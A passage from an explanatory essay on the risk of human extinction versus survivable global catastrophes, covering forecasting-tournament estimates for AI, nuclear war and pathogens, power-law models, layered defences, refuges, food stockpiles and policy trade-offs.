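| Engineered pathogens | Superforecasters | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1.3% |
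| Natural pathogens | Experts | 0.85% | 0.01% | 1.2% |
| Natural pathogens | Superforecasters | 1% | 0.0018% | 0.2% |
| Other natural hazards | Superforecasters | 0.05% | 0.0043% | 9% |

These are ratios of medians, which may differ from the ratio a typical forecaster had in mind. The disease figures are the weakest. The organisers worried that open discussion might spread dangerous ideas, so they asked about these outcomes in a separate survey, and only seven biorisk experts completed the final round.

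Superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe was almost twice as likely as an AI catastrophe, but that AI was five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. Many forecasters pointed out that a nuclear war would probably spare remote islands and much of the Southern Hemisphere. They disagreed about whether an AI would make the effort to kill people in such places, and whether it might make the whole planet uninhabitable.

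The two groups also disagreed more about extinction than about catastrophe. For engineered pathogens, the experts' forecast was about four times the superforecasters' for catastrophe and a hundred times for extinction. For nuclear weapons, it was twice as high for catastrophe and seven times as high for extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that disagreement about nuclear winter could explain the sevenfold gap. But Williams reports that superforecasters and the experts as a whole both gave about a 6 per cent chance that, at some point before 2100, world production of the main crops would fall by at least 70 per cent within three years. Most thought nuclear war was the most likely cause. Part of the disagreement may therefore be about whether people could survive such harvests.

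The ratio also rises with the length of the forecast. In superforecasters' estimates for AI, it rises from 1 per cent by 2030 to 4 per cent by 2050 and 18 per cent by 2100. For nuclear weapons, it rises from 0.2 to 0.5 to 2 per cent over the same periods. Forecasters may have expected later technology to be deadlier, or thought that survivors of an early catastrophe would take decades to die out.

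### Did later forecasts agree?

Participants made their last forecasts in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the AI figures are now mainly of historical interest. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion.

In a later study, the institute brought together people who were worried about AI and people who were sceptical. The two groups' forecasts of an existential catastrophe from AI differed by about 20 percentage points. Josh Rosenberg, who worked on the study, explained in a forum comment that "existential catastrophe" included extinction and unrecoverable collapse, such as a population staying below one million for a million years. We therefore cannot tell from these forecasts how likely the participants thought it was that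 everyone would die.

Metaculus users gave AI a higher ratio of extinction risk to catastrophe risk than either group in the tournament. Hadshar and the institute cite Metaculus figures of 3.99 per cent for an AI failure that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 and 1.9 per cent for extinction from AI, a ratio of almost one half. Metaculus has also asked conditional questions, such as whether a catastrophe that kills 10 per cent of people will kill 95 per cent. Even a confident yes would not be a forecast of extinction, because a loss of 95 per cent would leave 400 million people. In 2021, Metaculus users gave a 0.17 per cent chance that disease would kill more than 95 per cent of people by 2100. That is 14 times the superforecasters' figure for a disease that leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive, though different people made the two forecasts.

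In *The Precipice*, Ord estimated the risk of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at 1 in 10 from AI, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war and 1 in 10,000 from natural pandemics. He meant these figures only to show the right order of magnitude. They cover unrecoverable collapse and dystopia as well as extinction, and he gave no matching figures for lesser catastrophes, so we cannot use them to calculate how likely a catastrophe is to kill everyone rather than most people.

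Ord and the superforecasters disagree even about whether engineered pandemics or nuclear war is the larger risk. Ord considers engineered pandemics 33 times as dangerous, while the superforecasters thought nuclear weapons about seven times as likely to cause extinction as engineered pathogens. Ord's broader definition probably does not explain the disagreement, since a nuclear war could easily cause a collapse that people survive. Thorstad also disputes Ord's figure for natural pandemics. He argues in *Exaggerating the risks*, part 13, that hardly anyone believes 10,000 repetitions of Covid-19 would include an existential catastrophe, so Ord needs to explain how a worse natural pandemic could cause one.

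### Can past disasters predict larger ones?

Another approach is to extend the pattern of past disasters. In his 2008 paper on catastrophe and social collapse, Hanson used the fact that the sizes of many kinds of disaster roughly follow a power law. The chance that an event kills more than *D* people is then proportional to

*D*^−α.

A smaller α means that very large disasters are more common relative to small ones. If the law holds beyond the largest disaster on record, an event that kills at least a tenth of humanity has a 10^−α chance of being large enough to kill everyone. That chance is 10 per cent if α is 1 and about 40 per cent if α is 0.4, a value close to some estimates of α for war deaths.

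This calculation assumes that the last survivors are no harder to kill than anyone else, but they may live in remote places or have unusual immunity. To allow for this, we could apply the power law to the death toll multiplied by the starting population and divided by the number of survivors. This adjusted figure is close to the death toll for small disasters but rises steeply when few people survive. The table shows the chance that a catastrophe which kills a tenth of 8 billion people goes on to kill everyone or, in the last column, to leave fewer than 5,000.

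| α | Last survivors no harder to kill | Last survivors much harder to kill |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 40% | 0.14% |
| 1 | 10% | 0.000007% |

Both columns fit the record of small disasters equally well, because no recorded disaster has come close enough to extinction to show which is right.

The tournament's forecasts for engineered pathogens show a similar split. Biorisk experts gave a 10.25 per cent chance of one killing more than 1 per cent of people and a 3 per cent chance of it killing more than 10 per cent. If another tenfold increase in deaths reduced the chance by the same factor, the chance of everyone dying would be 0.9 per cent, close to the 1 per cent they forecast. The same calculation for superforecasters gives 0.16 per cent, but they forecast 0.01 per cent. Only the experts' forecasts fit the assumption that the last survivors are no harder to kill, though the forecasters may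 not have reasoned this way.

### What does humanity's survival so far tell us?

The two limits on natural extinction risk that Rodriguez used, 1 in 14,000 and 1 in 870,000 a year, come from Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019). A species with a constant yearly risk of 1 in 14,000 would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of surviving for 200,000 years, as ours has. The stricter limit of 1 in 870,000 is less certain, because a genus facing that risk would have a 10 per cent chance of lasting the roughly two million years that *Homo* has.

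An annual risk of 1 in 870,000 adds up to about 0.009 per cent between 2022 and 2100. The superforecasters' medians for natural pathogens and other natural hazards total 0.006 per cent, just within that limit.

This method assumes that the danger has stayed roughly constant and that our survival is fair evidence about it. Only a surviving species can examine its own history, so we would find an unbroken record even if most species like ours had died out. Other mammals provide a check, because we can also study the species that went extinct. Mammal species typically last about a million years, which suggests a similar level of risk. Baum cautions that the limit also does not account for how fragile modern civilisation may be when several threats interact.

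The limit is almost no guide to the risk from new technology. Nuclear weapons have existed for about 80 years, and even if they carried a 1 per cent risk of extinction every year, we would have had a 45 per cent chance of surviving until now. A pathogen that nobody has made yet has no record at all. Hanson's method has the same problem, because past wars and epidemics show only how bad disasters were with the weapons and germs of their time. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part I* accepts a very low limit for natural disease but attributes more than 99 per cent of the extinction risk from biology to technology, which the limit does not cover.

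### Is the risk of extinction from nuclear war far lower?

Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions made in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, compares the tournament's forecasts of nuclear extinction risk with a personal estimate of about 6 in a trillion per year. The forecasts are between 1.6 million and 35 million times as high, depending on the averaging method.

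Grilo reached this number by combining two others. The first is a yearly risk of about 6 in 100 trillion that any war causes extinction, from 111 statistical models of the deaths in past wars. Someone else had used a single power-law model and got 1 in 10,000, more than a billion times as high. The second comes from multiplying three probabilities:

- a 1.31 per cent chance each year that someone uses a nuclear weapon in war;
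- a 4.22 per cent chance that this leaves the world with too little food;
- a one-in-a-million chance that such a famine causes extinction.

Together these give about 6 in 10 billion. Grilo then took the geometric mean of the two results (the square root of their product). An ordinary average would have been about 47 times the geometric mean.

The result depends almost entirely on the one-in-a-million figure, Grilo's answer to the conditional question. Grilo derived it from the typical lifespan of a mammal species, a million years. One commenter objected that this is the risk to a species in ordinary conditions, not during a global famine. Grilo replied that humans are normally so much safer than other mammals that a famine would only raise our risk to theirs. That may be true, but the lifespan of mammal species is not evidence for it. Luke Oman, who helped to model nuclear winter, once guessed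 that the largest nuclear war usually modelled would have a 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 chance of causing human extinction. Grilo considers this compatible with the lower figure because Oman had a more severe war in mind.

Another commenter argued that any estimate this low must allow for the model being wrong. If there is a 1 per cent chance that the superforecasters are right to put the yearly risk up to 2050 at about 3.6 in a million, and the risk is otherwise zero, the average yearly risk is 3.6 in 100 million, about 6,000 times Grilo's estimate. Grilo answered that the superforecasters could be right only if the model missed 99.9998 per cent of the risk, and that people tend to give very rare events far too high a probability. Someone who knew nothing about lotteries might guess that a ticket has a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning when the true chance is 1 in 100 million.

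Grilo has a good case that the tournament's figures are too high. Even in Xia's worst scenario, about a billion people would still have food, and several of the tournament's teams thought it almost impossible for a nuclear war to leave fewer than 5,000 people. But this evidence does not justify an estimate of a few in a trillion, since nobody understands how societies would behave in such a famine well enough to be that confident. A third commenter agreed that the direct risk of extinction is low, but thought most of the existential risk from nuclear war was indirect, because a war might release hidden biological weapons or help a permanent dictatorship take power.

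### Why are these numbers so uncertain?

Forecasters of extinction can't quickly learn whether they were right, and if it happens, nobody will be left to score them. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, describe the subject as having "slow accuracy feedback and elusive proxies for long-run outcomes". The tournament's organisers partly got round this by rewarding people for predicting what other participants would forecast. The fifth of superforecasters who were best at this gave AI a ratio of about 5 per cent, well below the 18 per cent for superforecasters as a whole. But their success may only show that superforecasters know each other's opinions.

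Individual forecasts also varied enormously around the medians. Grilo found that the 95th percentile of the AI extinction forecasts, converted to yearly risks, was 489,000 times the 5th percentile, even after leaving out seven people who had answered zero. The factor for nuclear extinction was 5,760. The choice of experts may also have affected the results. About 42 per cent of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 per cent of superforecasters, and people in that movement may already have been more worried about extinction.

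The format of the question can also affect the estimates. In a survey of the public, people gave estimates about a million times lower when asked for odds, such as 1 in 1,000, than when asked for percentages. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute expected a smaller effect on experts and superforecasters, but the tournament had not tested this.

Researchers have few models with which to correct these judgements. They can simulate how soot would cool the planet and reduce harvests, but they have no comparable model of how a famine would reduce a billion people to a few thousand. For engineered pathogens and advanced AI, they have even less modelling to rely on.

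The ratio would depend on what counts as a catastrophe even if the forecasts were perfect. If the threshold for a catastrophe from engineered pathogens were 1 per cent of people dead instead of 10, the biorisk experts' forecasts would imply a 10 per cent chance of extinction given a catastrophe, down from 33 per cent, even though their forecast of extinction would not change.

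## What does the distinction change about what to do?

People learn to manage most dangers by trial and error. They have lived through many epidemics, droughts and industrial accidents, and after each one the survivors could find out what had gone wrong. Bostrom argued that this approach cannot work for extinction, because nobody would remain to apply the lesson. People would have to foresee the danger and pay to prevent it.

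Smaller disasters can still provide some evidence about larger ones, but most of the serious existential risks have no precedent. Bostrom therefore recommended influencing the order in which people develop new technologies so that, for instance, vaccines and disease sensors arrive before new biological weapons.

But surviving a catastrophe doesn't guarantee a second chance, because people can use what they learn only if they keep or regain some control over what happens next.

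### Three layers of defence

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, describe three layers of protection. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting. Response stops it from growing into a global catastrophe. Resilience stops a global catastrophe from ending in extinction, either at once or after a long decline. Humanity dies out only if all three layers fail, so the probability of extinction from a given hazard is

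*c* × *g* × *e*,

where *c* is the chance that prevention fails, *g* is the chance that response then fails, and *e* is the chance that resilience fails after that. If these are 10, 20 and 5 per cent, the chance of extinction is 0.1 per cent. Halving any one of them halves the result.

| Change | Chance of a catastrophe | Chance of a global catastrophe | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 2% | 0.1% |
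| Prevention fails half as often | 5% | 1% | 0.05% |
| Response fails half as often | 10% | 1% | 0.05% |
| Resilience fails half as often | 10% | 2% | 0.05% |

Someone who cares only about extinction should be indifferent between the last three rows. Better resilience might prevent extinction without saving most people, though, so someone who also cares about the people alive today should prefer better prevention or response, either of which also halves the chance of a global catastrophe.

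Each figure is the chance that a layer fails once the earlier layers have failed, so multiplying them doesn't assume that the layers fail independently. But improving one layer can change the figure for another. Suppose better hospitals stopped the milder half of the pandemics that would otherwise have become global, and that this half could never have caused extinction. Then *g* would fall from 20 to 10 per cent, *e* would rise from 5 to 10 per cent, and the risk of extinction would stay at 0.1 per cent.

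Halving one figure may also cost far more than halving another. A large asteroid hitting the Earth is almost certain to cause a global catastrophe, so *g* is close to 100 per cent and money spent on response would achieve little. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would spend the money on finding and deflecting asteroids, and on securing food supplies in case those efforts fail. Where all three layers have a reasonable chance of working, they recommend strengthening all three if the budget is large enough, since each layer becomes more expensive to improve once people have taken the cheapest steps. If the budget is small, strengthening only one may be best.

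### Would refuges help?

A refuge is the most direct way to strengthen the last layer. In *Existential Risks: Exploring a Robust Risk Reduction Strategy*, the philosopher Karim Jebari (2015) proposes isolated, self-sufficient underground refuges. He borrows the idea of a safety barrier from engineers, who assume that a system will fail in some way they did not foresee and add protection that works whatever the cause. People would have to live in the refuges all the time, because anyone who entered after an alarm might bring in an infection that had not yet caused symptoms.

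Jebari compares this with a colony on the Moon. Scaling up an estimate for a four-person base, he calculates that an 80-person colony would cost about $700 billion to build and $150 billion a year to run, which he considers optimistic. The industry it would need to be self-sufficient would cost more. He thinks refuges on Earth could offer similar protection for a fraction of the price.

*Isolated Refuges for Surviving Global Catastrophes* (Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra, 2015) examines how a refuge could keep a small population alive without relying on anything from the surface. The refuge would need food, which the paper suggests making by chemical synthesis, and a way to get rid of waste heat, for which it suggests siting the refuge in ice or near running groundwater.

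Beckstead (2015), in *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?*, is more sceptical. Building a refuge makes sense only if a global catastrophe happens, the people inside survive it, and they can then help civilisation recover when people outside could not. He finds few hazards that fit:

- **Hostile AI:** a powerful enemy would probably have little trouble destroying the refuge.
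- **Climate change, supernovae and gamma-ray bursts:** the environmental damage would last too long for a refuge to help much.
- **Nuclear winter, asteroids and supervolcanoes:** many people outside would survive the immediate effects, and a refuge would add little to the world's total food, skills or population.
- **Pandemics:** a refuge might matter if someone had engineered a disease to kill everyone, but even then its occupants would be unlikely to be the only survivors.

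Cotton-Barratt and colleagues are slightly more hopeful about deliberate attackers, and think refuges might help against them. But they note that an attacker who wanted to leave no survivors could anticipate people's plans to survive.

Some of the protection a refuge would offer already exists. Switzerland has bunkers for its whole population, with about a million places to spare and enough food for four and a half months. American nuclear submarines carry more than 100 people and can stay underwater for over 90 days. Beckstead also counts more than 100 largely uncontacted peoples. He thinks a new refuge could still provide extra protection in a food crisis or a social collapse, because its occupants would be isolated from the disorder outside and organised in advance.

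A refuge's cost per life saved depends on whether we count future lives. Suppose a refuge for 100 people costs a billion dollars and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of making the difference between extinction and recovery. If we count only the occupants, it saves a hundredth of a life on average, at 100 billion dollars per life. If we also count Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives, the cost falls to a tenth of a cent per life. Even if the future holds only 40 billion lives, the cost is 250 dollars per life.

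These figures are invented, and the result depends heavily on the 1 in 10,000 chance. If Beckstead's objections reduced that chance to one in a billion, each life in the shorter future would cost 25 million dollars, which is no longer cheap. In a future with 10¹⁶ lives, each would still cost only 100 dollars, so someone who expects a vast future could favour refuges that will almost certainly never be needed. That person should still ask whether spending the money on something else would reduce the risk more.

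### Food, seeds and knowledge

Emergency foods that need little sunlight, such as mushrooms or protein from bacteria, would help after a nuclear war, asteroid impact or volcanic eruption that darkened the sky. They would do little against a hostile AI or a germ that killed people directly. Unlike a refuge, they could save billions of people as well as the species, so the case for them doesn't depend on how much we value future generations.

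Stored food works against a wider range of disasters. Other researchers had proposed decentralised stockpiles, which Jebari calls relatively cheap and probably effective. A supply that would feed 8 billion people for one day would feed 8 million for nearly three years, if the survivors could reach it and it did not spoil. A fairly small stockpile could therefore do a lot to prevent extinction, even though it would do almost nothing to prevent mass starvation.

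Stores of seeds and technical books would do little for someone hungry in the first winter, but they could later help survivors restart farming and industry, and so raise *p*, the chance of recovery. Beckstead quotes a description of remote facilities planned to protect crop seeds from nuclear war, asteroid strikes and climate change. Seeds and books should be much cheaper to keep than a permanently occupied refuge. But a single remote store is of little use to survivors on another continent, and the world's libraries already hold much of the knowledge survivors would need.

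### Should preventing extinction come first?

Bostrom proposed a rule of thumb he called Maxipok, "Maximize the probability of an okay outcome". An okay outcome is any that avoids existential catastrophe. Under this rule, preventing extinction, unrecoverable collapse and permanent dictatorship takes priority over preventing disasters from which humanity would recover.

Others think survivable catastrophes deserve as much attention, partly because they are more likely. In a post for GiveWell (2015), Beckstead judged that extinction was much less likely than other global catastrophes for every hazard he knew of, except possibly advanced AI. He expected most people who focus on extinction to agree. He also thought civilisation would probably recover from a global catastrophe, though he was very unsure how likely recovery was.

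The chance of failure determines how much survivable catastrophes should matter to someone who holds the total view and expects a vast future. Survivable catastrophes cost as much of the future as extinction does when

chance of failed recovery = P(extinction) / [P(catastrophe) − P(extinction)].

The table applies this to the 2022 tournament forecasts for the period up to 2100. If the chance of failed recovery is higher than the figure shown, survivable catastrophes account for most of the expected loss.

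| Hazard | Experts' forecasts | Superforecasters' forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 33% | 22% |
| Nuclear weapons | 7% | 1.9% |
| Engineered pathogens | 50% | 1.3% |

On the superforecasters' figures, nuclear wars that leave survivors matter more than those that kill everyone if even one in fifty of them leads to permanent collapse. Even that rate may be too pessimistic about recovery, since most wars that met the tournament's threshold for a catastrophe would leave billions alive. For AI the required share is higher, but survivors of a takeover might have almost no chance of regaining control. Someone who accepts the total view could therefore focus on survivable catastrophes for some hazards and on extinction for others.

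### How could a survivable disaster lead to extinction?

A catastrophe that could not kill everyone might still leave people less able to deal with the next one. In *The Precipice*, Ord calls anything that raises existential risk in this way a risk factor, and gives war between great powers as an example. Such a war could destroy the trust countries need to control a pandemic or regulate a dangerous technology, even if the fighting never threatened the species.

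The effect could be large, because a single risk factor may weaken all three layers. In the earlier example, a war that doubled each layer's chance of failure would raise the risk of extinction from 0.1 to 0.8 per cent. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues illustrate this with the deadliest accident in aviation history, a collision between two planes on a runway. A terrorist attack at another airport had diverted flights to that airport, and the congestion forced planes to taxi on the runway used for take-off.

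*Governing Boring Apocalypses* (Liu, Lauta and Maas, 2024) argues that researchers pay too much attention to spectacular events. It describes existential risk as the product of hazard, vulnerability and exposure, where "a hazard is what kills us, and a vulnerability is how we die". An earthquake is a hazard, weak buildings make a city vulnerable to it, and the city's location in an earthquake zone exposes it. The same earthquake might do little harm to a city with stronger buildings.

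They also sort vulnerabilities by how they arise. Some are part of being human, such as our constant need for food. Others, such as the lack of an asteroid defence, refuges and alternative foods, exist because people have failed to act. People create some by their actions, such as planting the same few crops everywhere, so that one disease could ruin harvests worldwide. People keep others on purpose. A country that prepares to launch nuclear missiles on warning of an attack accepts some risk of an accidental war to make its threat more credible.

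This approach gives governments more options, because they can reduce a vulnerability without knowing which hazard will come. *No Place to Hide?* finds that good government, low inequality and decentralised supplies help against many kinds of catastrophe, though some measures conflict with others. For instance, a country that relies less on trade may be safer when trade stops, but even Australia, which does best across the widest range of disasters, needs trade and cooperation.

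Liu and colleagues suggest that slow or indirect routes to extinction may be more likely than sudden ones, but they give no probabilities. Almost any social problem can weaken a society, so the argument needs estimates of how much each one adds to the risk. Without them, a government cannot tell whether to spend its next billion on crop diversity, public trust or asteroid detection. It is easier to accept the weaker claim in *Extinction of the human species* that a civilisation which handles lesser catastrophes well will have more resources, foresight and ability to cooperate when it faces a threat of extinction.

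### What would ordinary cost-benefit analysis recommend?

Governments already spend money to reduce small risks of death, such as those from road accidents. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023) that the same standards justify spending much more on catastrophic risks than governments do now, even if we count only the people alive today.

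Suppose a country of 330 million people values preventing one death at 10 million dollars. A programme that reduced the chance of everyone dying by 0.1 percentage points would prevent 330,000 deaths in expectation, worth 3.3 trillion dollars. If the catastrophe would have killed only 99 per cent of people, the programme would still be worth about 3.27 trillion dollars, so the difference between extinction and near-extinction hardly affects the result.

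Baum (2015) argues that many people who are unwilling to act for the sake of the far future may still support measures that protect it, because a catastrophe could happen soon. Bostrom himself thought that more spending on disease monitoring, quarantine and similar defences would probably be worthwhile even without considering existential risk.

Concern for the future would justify some measures that cost-benefit analysis would not. In a cost-benefit analysis, a refuge that saves 100 people is worth at most a billion dollars even if it is certain to work, and far less once we multiply by the small chance that anyone needs it. The two sides can therefore agree on preventing wars and containing pandemics but disagree about measures that would help only the last survivors.

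### Does "survivable" sound tolerable?

Under Maxipok, a war that killed 99 per cent of humanity would count as an okay outcome if the survivors' descendants recovered. Bostrom did not think such a war would be acceptable, and he offered Maxipok as a rule of thumb that leaves room for other moral aims. But *Endgame Philosophy* objects that his grid gives less importance to disasters that cause planet-wide suffering without ending humanity. Officials who used Maxipok without its qualifications might also give these disasters too little importance.

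Calling a catastrophe "survivable" could also encourage recklessness. A government that expected its country to survive a nuclear war might be more willing to risk one, especially if its leaders had places in a bunker. This is a reason to state the expected number of deaths whenever we use the word.

Treating extinction as uniquely important has dangers too. Bostrom argued that if a country refused to control a technology that would very probably cause an existential catastrophe, others might have to attack it as a last resort. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp criticise an approach to existential risk that includes this willingness to take exceptional action. If the catastrophe really were nearly certain, Bostrom's conclusion would be hard to reject. But leaders who overestimated the danger could start a terrible war to prevent an extinction that was never going to happen.

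### Could awareness of extinction make people less willing to prevent it?

In *The Paradox of Doom*, the economists Growiec and Prettner (2025) argue that people who learn that humanity may soon die out might spend less on preventing it, rather than more. Someone who may not be alive in fifty years has less reason to give up something today for a benefit that will arrive then. A higher risk of extinction therefore makes people more impatient, even though preventing extinction often requires patience.

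In their model, each year a person has a chance *m* of dying from ordinary causes and humanity has a chance *M* of going extinct. A selfish person multiplies the value of a benefit by (1 − *m*)(1 − *M*) for every year of delay. That person doesn't care which of the two risks is higher, since an ordinary death and extinction would both prevent them from enjoying the benefit.

People who care about their descendants as much as themselves treat the two risks differently. If every death is balanced by a birth, someone in the family will still be there to benefit, so *m* drops out and the yearly factor is just 1 − *M*. Having children insures against one's own death, but not against an event that kills the children too. The table shows how much of a benefit's value remains if it arrives in fifty years.

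| Yearly risks | Selfish person | Family of constant size |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary death 1%, extinction 0.1% | 58% | 95% |
| Ordinary death 2%, extinction 0.1% | 35% | 95% |
| Ordinary death 1%, extinction 1.1% | 35% | 58% |

An extra percentage point of either risk has almost the same effect on the selfish person, but only the risk of extinction makes the family less patient. Growiec and Prettner also consider a gene's point of view. A child carries only about half of a parent's genes, so replacing each death with one birth only partly insures the gene, and both risks cause some impatience.

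In the model, people respond to the risk they believe they face. Growiec and Prettner think governments now behave as if the risk of extinction were almost zero, which gives them no reason to prevent it. Correcting this belief would give governments a reason to act but also make people less patient, so the overall effect could be disappointing. Growiec and Prettner recommend binding agreements, such as carbon prices and weapons treaties, that would keep long-term policies in place when people became less patient.

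They allow one exception. If people believe that a measure will reduce the risk of extinction, they can expect a longer future and become more patient again. Permanently cutting the yearly risk from 1.1 to 0.1 per cent would raise humanity's expected future from about 90 years to about 1,000, which is a strong incentive even for people who give some weight to impatience. A temporary cut would gain much less, as in Thorstad's model.

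The paradox is therefore most convincing for measures that take decades to work or that people doubt will work at all. Growiec and Prettner calculate how extinction risk affects patience, but their model doesn't include the choice of how much to spend on prevention, and they present no experiment showing that people become more impatient when they learn about the risk. If they are right, campaigners who warn about extinction should also explain which measures would reduce the danger and why those measures are likely to work.
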